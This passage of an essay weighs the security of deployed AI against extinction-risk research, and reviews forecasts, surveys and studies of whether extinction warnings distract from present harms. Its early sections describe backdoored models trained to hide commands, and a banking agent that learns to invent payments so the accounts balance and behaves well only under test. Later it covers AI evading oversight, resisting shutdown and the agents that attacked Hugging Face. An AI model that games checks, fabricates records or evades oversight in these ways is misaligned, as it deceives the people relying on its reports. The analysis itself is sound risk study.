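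The experiments so far fall well short of this scenario. The SilentCall agents learned only to hide a single command. To be useful, a loyal model would have to judge what would help its master and what others would notice, even in situations nobody had foreseen. But training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects, so an attacker might not have to specify every situation. The catastrophe is speculative, but it depends on methods that researchers have already demonstrated in simpler forms. Defences against poisoned data and dishonest insiders would reduce the risk.

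### A correctly signed model with the wrong goal

Protecting a model's integrity keeps it as its developer trained it. If the training went wrong, the same controls preserve the mistake.

Suppose the bank buys an agent to find out why its records of customers' payments sometimes don't add up. The developer trains it on 1,000 practice cases. At the end of each case, an automated checker gives the agent one point if the accounts balance. In 900 cases, the agent can find the missing payment and enter it. The other 100 are faulty because somebody forgot to include the records the agent needs.

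An honest agent explains the 900 discrepancies it can, reports that it can't explain the other 100, and scores 900. Another agent also explains the 900, but whenever it gets stuck it invents a payment that makes the accounts balance, so it scores 1,000. Training strengthens whatever earns points, so the developer ends up with the second agent, despite wanting one that explains discrepancies.

Nobody has tampered with anything. The practice cases came from a known source, the staff were honest and the code did what its authors intended. The developer signs the model, and it correctly passes the bank's signature and hardware checks, because its weights are exactly the ones the developer produced. The model has no secret trigger for a backdoor scanner to find.

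The bank then tests the agent on 200 old discrepancies that its staff have already explained. The agent can solve all of them, so it has no reason to invent anything and gets full marks. A month later it finds a discrepancy caused by a thief. It can't trace the missing £4,000, so it records a payment that never happened, and the accounts balance.

Some of the shared controls would limit the damage. If staff must approve any entry above £500 that the agent proposes, one of them might ask to see the evidence for this one. A log outside the agent's control would show who made the false entry. These controls restrict what the agent can do but don't change its goal.

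To change the agent's goal, the developer would have to fix the faulty cases, reward the agent for admitting that it is stuck, and retrain it. The bank could have found the problem by including some unsolvable cases in its test. Even then, the test might miss the problem in a more capable agent that could tell a test from real work and behaved well only in the test.

Retraining changes the weights, so the new files would not match the old signature. Until the developer signs the corrected model, the bank's software will reject it and keep accepting the one that invents payments.

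## Whether the security of deployed AI is the more pressing concern

Signing models, monitoring agents and checking training data all take money and skilled people, and so does research on keeping a future AI from causing human extinction. People who make the priority claim want the next pound or hour to go to the systems already in use. Few of them write the argument out in full, but it has four premises:

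1. Insecure AI is harming people now, or soon will.
2. Known measures reduce that harm.
3. Those measures get too little money and effort.
4. Human extinction caused by AI is improbable, remote or impossible to estimate.

The conclusion concerns only the next unit of effort, so somebody can accept it and still want some research on extinction to continue.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, makes a typical version of the argument, urging policymakers and researchers to spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent AI risks. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a similar case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Their main concerns were inequality and abuses of power by governments and companies. Anyone who uses their argument to prioritise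 security also has to show that additional money should go to preventing tampering rather than to, say, reducing biased lending.

### Present harm

Few losses from tampering have been documented so far, so the best support for the claim of imminent harm comes from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters also thought that such an event, if it happens at all, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. Together, their answers imply a chance of roughly one in three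 by then.

Much of this harm would not involve tampering. The forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which can happen without an attacker, and cyberattacks, many of which would use AI against ordinary software. Their cybercrime forecasts also include harm that does not involve tampering. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents thought deepfakes and personalised messages would drive the losses, and model signing does not prevent scams that use them.

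Those who consider the security of deployed AI more pressing can argue that exposure to tampering is growing, since AI systems can now move money and thousands of companies may share one base model. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that tampering is already one of the larger harms AI causes.

### Measures that work

Some security measures are easier to verify. Checking a publisher's signature reveals whether even one weight has changed, and a list of approved accounts stops a fraudulent payment even when the assistant follows all the attacker's instructions. Lazar and colleagues argue that reducing present AI risks in general doesn't require waiting for a scientific advance: "We can mitigate these risks now". They also ask why anyone should trust society to manage the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work of managing today's.

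Other measures work less well. Attackers who adapt have beaten most published defences against prompt injection, and no scanner finds every backdoor. No one has measured how much money the better controls save real companies.

The premise also favours security only if work to prevent extinction achieves less, but some of that work is just as practical. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that governments could reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. All three would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause.

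The results of security work can be checked sooner than those of work on long-term risk. A bank can test its payment limits in an afternoon by sending itself a false invoice, but nobody can run a similar test of whether a treaty on greenhouse gases has made extinction less likely. This makes security easier to manage, though long-term work can still have large benefits that are hard to measure.

### Too little effort

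The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction, but they think society spends far too little preparing for catastrophes, including those that AI makes worse. Their main comparison is with pandemics. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments didn't pay this before covid and have paid only a fraction of it since. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters for rewarding relief more than prevention.

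Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state. Companies keep everyday losses manageable because each one pays to protect itself, but markets misprice rare disasters that hit everyone at once. Lloyd's of London does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, and has warned that losses could greatly exceed what the insurance market can absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that security specialists, unlike those who study pandemics or finance, have no tradition of modelling such disasters.

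One objection to prioritising security is that it already has paying customers. A bank that fears losing money will buy protection without government or charitable help, and in IBM's 2026 survey most organisations planned to spend more on security. Research on extinction risk has no such customers, because everyone would share the benefit and it can't be sold to individual buyers. If neglect is a reason to fund a field, it seems to favour extinction research.

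But a bank pays only for its own protection. It has little reason to pay the volunteers who maintain an open-source project that thousands of other companies also use, or to check the public web pages that every developer uses to train models. So the premise is much stronger for shared software, datasets and model libraries than for companies' own defences. A funder who accepts the priority claim should direct additional money to these shared resources.

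### Whether AI could kill everyone

The premise about extinction combines three claims that people often conflate: that the danger is improbable, that it is far off, and that nobody can say how probable it is. These claims give one another little support, and the last undermines the first, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of extinction has no grounds for calling it low.

In 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues published the most detailed attempt to test whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anybody survived.

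Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team found pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

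Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, was also a possible route. More carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to arrange the production without international monitors noticing.

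Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction by any route: extinction as an objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after people were gone. The team thought this immensely difficult and ruled out extinction by accident. But Vermeer says somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. His own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "It is not absurd to say it could."

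The study therefore supports the priority claim less than its reputation suggests. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the team accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. Vermeer's own account doesn't go that far, and his team left open two of the three routes it examined.

*Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the study's conclusion "vastly overconfident" and criticizes the team for leaving out many of the reasons leading AI researchers expect the danger. One is that a system far better than people at science might find a way to cause extinction that the three-person RAND team had not thought of.

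No study could rule out an unknown method, which is close to Vermeer's objection to the whole debate. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that predictions of extinction look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events will unfold. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who puts the chance of extinction at almost zero, since they also have to assume how systems that don't yet exist would behave.

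### How soon, and how long preparation takes

Brookings argued in July 2025 that powerful AI was a long way off because progress had slowed. It cited, among other evidence, OpenAI's trouble with an early version of GPT-5 and a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. That last claim has held up poorly, since by November 2026 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

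There is better evidence that the danger has not yet arrived. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did some of these things on a small scale, but people still shut them down.

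Forecasts of when more capable systems will come differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters gave 2047 as their median year for artificial general intelligence, and experts gave a slightly later one. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, with results that would make today's judgements about its limits worthless. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that by November 2026 the group expected an AI able to replace an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees and, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI already causes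 real harm.

Even a distant danger can require work now if preparing for it takes long enough. Suppose a reliable way to check a model's aims would take 15 years to develop. If dangerous systems arrive in 2047, researchers could wait until 2032 to begin. But if they arrive in 2035, researchers who begin in 2026 will finish six years too late. The median forecast of when such systems will arrive is therefore a poor guide to when to start, because much of the risk falls before that date.

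The other reason to start early is that people who lost control of AI systems could not fix the mistake afterwards. Security improves largely through failure. For example, a bank loses £4,000, finds out how, and changes its payment software. But *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in the journal Science, warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems.

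Some sceptics expect plenty of warning. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes his own 2018 book: "I think we'll see any new security risks coming long before they get here." He also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that grumpy and annoying machines will arrive before belligerent ones. The agents of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. But a warning helps only if people act on it in time, and when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June 2026, the staff on call let the tests continue.

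Early research can also be wasted if later systems turn out to be quite different. Lazar and colleagues suspected in 2023 that most signatories thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If such an advance were needed, researchers would have little to work on until it happened. That objection has since weakened, because researchers can now study agents that deceive an automated scorer or break out of a test environment, without waiting for superhuman ones.

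### What surveys of experts measure

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

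| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are for catastrophes that kill more than 800 million people. Extinction would be less likely, since most such catastrophes would leave survivors.

The best-known survey to cover extinction itself is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

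Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that this mattered much. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%.

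That last result makes it unlikely that activists produced the 5% median. It also means that people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. Perhaps people just choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Answers also change with the wording of the question and with who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for the full automation of labour and for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person were more than 69 years apart. People who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard about the danger of AI gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of the extinction question, ten times the AI researchers' median.

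Insiders often give high estimates of AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would end normal life for his readers within a year. Shlegeris's estimate includes war and enslavement as well as death, so it does not measure the same risk as Hubinger's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates, which range from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

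The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes this spread as evidence that nobody knows how large the risk is. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her on two earlier studies, one giving a 30.5% chance of catastrophe and the other a 0.38% chance of extinction. She says that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She slightly overstates the disagreement, because some of the gap comes from differences in what the studies asked. The higher figure was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and the lower one was for extinction by the end of this century. Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10% "not unreasonable", largely agrees with her about how little is known. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

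Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Its organisers can compare the forecasts of smaller disasters with what happens, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. So far the systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But a good record on smaller disasters would be a reason to trust the forecasts of larger ones only if both had the same causes. A forecaster could predict losses from fraud accurately without being able to predict whether people will keep control of a superhuman system.

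### An invented comparison

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the probability. All the numbers in it are made up.

Suppose a security programme prevents $2 billion of losses a year. A government could spend the same money on a rival programme that makes human extinction slightly less likely. Value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would cost:

8,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $8,000,000,000,000,000, or $8 quadrillion

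The rival programme matches a year of the security programme if it lowers the probability of extinction by:

$2 billion ÷ $8 quadrillion = 0.00000025, or 2.5 in 10 million

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected loss averted | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $80 million | Security |
| 2.5 in 10 million | $2 billion | Neither |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | Extinction |
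| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | Extinction |

Researchers could check the $2 billion, at least roughly, by comparing companies that joined the security programme with similar ones that didn't, but they have no way to check the other number. Survey respondents choose between answers such as 1% and 5%, which differ by 160,000 times the change that decides the matter.

The result also depends on the total risk. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, the rival programme only has to remove one part in 200,000 of it, which sounds easy. If the chance is one in 10 million, the programme would be the worse choice even if it removed the danger completely. The programme might also do harm, for example by persuading a company that an unsafe model was safe, in which case the number in the first column would be negative.

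Changing the value assigned to a life doesn't solve the problem. At $10 million per life, the programmes tie at 2.5 in 100 million. Also counting the people who would otherwise be born in later centuries makes the number even smaller and no easier to measure.

### What to do about a number nobody can measure

One response is that small probabilities of vast harm still count. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. A government that ignores extinction because it can't measure the risk is in effect assuming a probability of zero, which has no better support than 5%. AI Impacts makes this point in defence of its survey: "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future." *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, goes further. Its title also states that all other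 work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

Taken that far, the argument would put any project ahead of any security programme if its supporters claimed that it cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and nobody could show that they were wrong. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". House insurance is also a weak comparison, because insurers have records of millions of fires.

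The opposite response is that policy should not be based on a probability nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) defend this view most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they first wrote two years earlier and republished after a new wave of extinction warnings. They argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI mislead policymakers and are "far too unreliable" to guide them.

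Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The first is to reason from past cases, as a car insurer does with records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second way is to reason from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a government can't easily justify relying on it to the people its policies burden. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such a forecast to a claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, which anyone would want evidence for before acting.

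They object to laws that restrict people's freedom, such as a ban on releasing open-weight models, when the case for those laws rests on a guess. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. Homeland Security News Wire presents this calculation as an example for AI research to follow. But the physicists understood the relevant laws of nature, while AI researchers have no equations that predict how a more capable model would behave.

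A rule against acting on unmeasured risks would also prevent a government from acting on new dangers, because they have no record. Officials could instead set a threshold, and would then need to know only whether a risk exceeds it. Under many frameworks for managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is "intolerable" and would normally trigger compulsory measures, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Shlegeris's estimate is well above such a threshold and the median expert's is far below it, so officials would still have to decide which estimate to believe.

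I think the unmeasured number weakens both sides about equally, because without it no one can show whether extinction research or security should come first. Putting security first is much easier to defend for a bank, which can protect its own customers but do little about extinction. A government or foundation that could fund either has no calculation to rely on.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

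Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction, but they take some alarming claims by AI companies seriously. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Narayanan and Kapoor find the wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study. Years before AI agents became a concern, Narayanan was teaching students about failures that could spread across the whole internet.

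If a shutdown of the internet would cost $2 trillion, a third invented programme that cut its probability by one in 1,000 each year would also be worth $2 billion a year. Nobody can measure a reduction that small very well either, so some of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to their own position. They would answer that the steps leading to such a shutdown are well understood. Malware has already spread around the world through a software update, and engineers can study how the damage would grow. The difference from extinction by AI is one of degree, but it is large, because extinction would require several steps that nobody has seen.

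Schneier reached a similar position, although he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. By 1 June he had written on his blog, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained that he had noticed the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and thought it a modest demand, since the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He considered AI a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

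Schneier signed without expecting extinction, so a count of signatures overstates how many experts expect it. He also agreed with Lazar and colleagues that more urgent risks from AI deserve more weight, which puts him close to the priority claim.

But he also thought some of the urgent risks were large. In the same post he wrote that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, because these systems act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", attacks that work against every copy of a system at once. For example, a backdoor in a base model could affect every company already using it.

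## Whether extinction warnings distract from present risks

Many critics of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement claimed that extinction warnings take attention or resources away from present risks. Evidence could settle the question, but few people on either side looked for any.

### The reactions of 2023

On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that extreme risks from future systems "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it". The next day, VentureBeat reported that many leading researchers thought the focus on extinction was hurting work on bias, misinformation and cybersecurity. In June, Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it.

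Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also copy one another's worries. They concluded that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources from current AI safety concerns", among which they listed cybersecurity. They added that rules written for a future superintelligence might suit present problems badly. For example, a ban on releasing open models could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

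The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present risks predates the statement. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the concern to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo.

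The fact that attention is finite doesn't prove that extinction warnings distract from present risks. The warnings might draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or interest in one danger of AI might lead people to others. For example, a bank's directors who read about extinction might ask, for the first time, what the bank's own AI assistant is allowed to do. Richards and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that talk of rogue AI at least draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

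### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics often add that AI companies warn of extinction to make money. This charge is about motives, while the distraction claim is about effects. A sincere warning could draw attention away from every other subject, and everybody could ignore a cynical one.

Some critics say AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in a 2023 essay for Scientific American that many of the industry's publications are full of hype. Others say the companies want rules that would keep out competitors. Lazar and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the regulations proposed by industry leaders would "further cement their power". The investor David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Nation's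 *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*.

Events in autumn 2026 suggest that AI companies' extinction warnings are not just marketing. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that his claims prompted Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Politicians began to demand hearings and pauses. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that this happened just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. It concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts that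 later that month OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to withhold it from sale.

These costs are recent, though. The executives who signed the 2023 statement gave up very little at the time, and Lazar and colleagues asked why the executives didn't shut down their data centres if they thought the danger was close. The newsletter Interconnects doubts that the new caution will last, because the companies are under heavy pressure to increase revenue.

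Costs are also a poor test of whether companies hope to profit from regulation, since a rule that costs every company something may cost small rivals more. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) describes another suspicion, that the industry's leaders want to slow down because they have spent too much on a race nobody can win. In that case, a pause would save them money. On the other hand, Texas Public Radio reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation. That would be odd if he hoped to profit from regulation, although a company can back both sides.

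The people who make these arguments have interests too. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems, and Meta's leaders had not signed the statement. Motives on either side are weak evidence of where anyone's attention went.

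### What the public worries about

The distraction claim is easiest to test on the public. If it is true of them, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms than people who don't.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments on this question in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the style would be the same across topics.

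Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked all three questions.

| Effect of reading about extinction | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
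| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

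Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, but did not reliably make them less concerned about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and was not reproduced in Study 3. The figures reported for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as Study 2's.

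*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding "rather definitive" and adds that extinction headlines seem to have increased concern about immediate harms. Only Study 1 clearly supports this second claim. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

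The experiments can't show much about how newsrooms allocate coverage or governments allocate money. A participant can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but an editor has one front page and a minister has a fixed budget. Participants also read five items once, while newspaper readers may see extinction stories for months and can skip the other news. The immediate harms in the study were ones such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and nobody has run the same experiment on concern about tampering.

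The study is still strong evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to individual opinion. Narayanan, one of the three critics who replied to the statement on the day it appeared, praised the paper and wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". The LessWrong post quotes him as saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also rejected the claim as it applies to advocacy groups, because safety and ethics campaigners had often unintentionally benefited from each other's work.

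Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about extinction came last overall. This result went against the researchers' sympathies, since they take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to mobilise against AI risk.

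If extinction is the least compelling theme, it seems unlikely to crowd out the others. But the method only compares messages with each other. It doesn't measure whether hearing about extinction makes the other themes less compelling. None of the six themes was cybersecurity.

Search data provide similar evidence, with some exceptions. In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance posted an analysis of Google searches on a forum where many members worry about extinction, and admitted to being closer to that side. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen since the warnings that spring. The analyst also used a statistical model to try to separate the effects of interest in extinction from those of interest in AI overall. The estimated effects of interest in extinction were mostly negligible, apart from a moderate fall in searches about copyright and a very small one in searches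 for "AI ethics". The analyst conceded that the model's assumptions were unrealistic.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. This counts against the claim that extinction warnings distract from present risks, because there was so little interest to divert. It also counts against the claim that the warnings help every other AI concern, since searches rose after news of a present harm.

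This may have changed in the autumn of 2026. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup's polls name AI or computers as the country's most important problem.

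### One resignation and seven hundred agents

Displacement is more plausible in the press because newspapers have limited space. Editors would run fewer or shorter stories about present risks to make room for stories about extinction.

The best evidence that extinction warnings distract from present risks comes from Narayanan, despite his change of mind. In October 2026 he and Kapoor wrote that "the warped media environment" puts extinction above better-grounded concerns. They said the agents that attacked Hugging Face and other targets that summer got "a smattering of headlines", while Coxon's resignation and the predictions of extinction that followed got "orders of magnitude" more attention. In July, soon after the attack became public, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

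Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a count of articles, but the gap in coverage they describe is so large that an exact figure might not matter. The dates matter more, because the attack became public in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his resignation can't have reduced the initial coverage of the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference mostly by news value. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the end of humanity frightens everyone. People worried about AI safety were also ready to publicise a warning as soon as there was a newsworthy event. Interconnects similarly says that "fear sells", and adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast.

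The attack may have helped Coxon. Interconnects compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of the events that dried the ground out. The quarrel over extinction also publicized the attack. Texas Public Radio, Big Technology and Singal all described it in articles about the quarrel, and some of their readers may not have heard of it before. Since many people see the attack as an early sign of lost control, it is hard to treat it as a rival to long-term risk.

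One small example of real displacement appears in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, an edition of a weekly newsletter. It listed several stories that would have received their own articles in a normal week, and attributed the lack of time partly to the reaction to Coxon. But one newsletter doesn't represent the whole press, and its writer was already short of time before Coxon resigned.

A better test would compare coverage of similar security incidents. If one bank's assistant leaked customer records in the week after a famous resignation, and another bank's did so in a quiet month, less coverage of the first leak would suggest that news of the resignation had displaced it. With enough such pairs, a researcher could measure the size of the effect. Until somebody does this, the 2026 episode is good evidence that editors prefer stories about extinction to stories about hacking, but weak evidence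 that the extinction stories draw readers away from the hacking ones.

### Governments and the renamed institutes

To show that extinction warnings distracted governments, a critic would need to find a law, budget or inspection aimed at present harms that officials dropped because they had shifted their attention to extinction risk.

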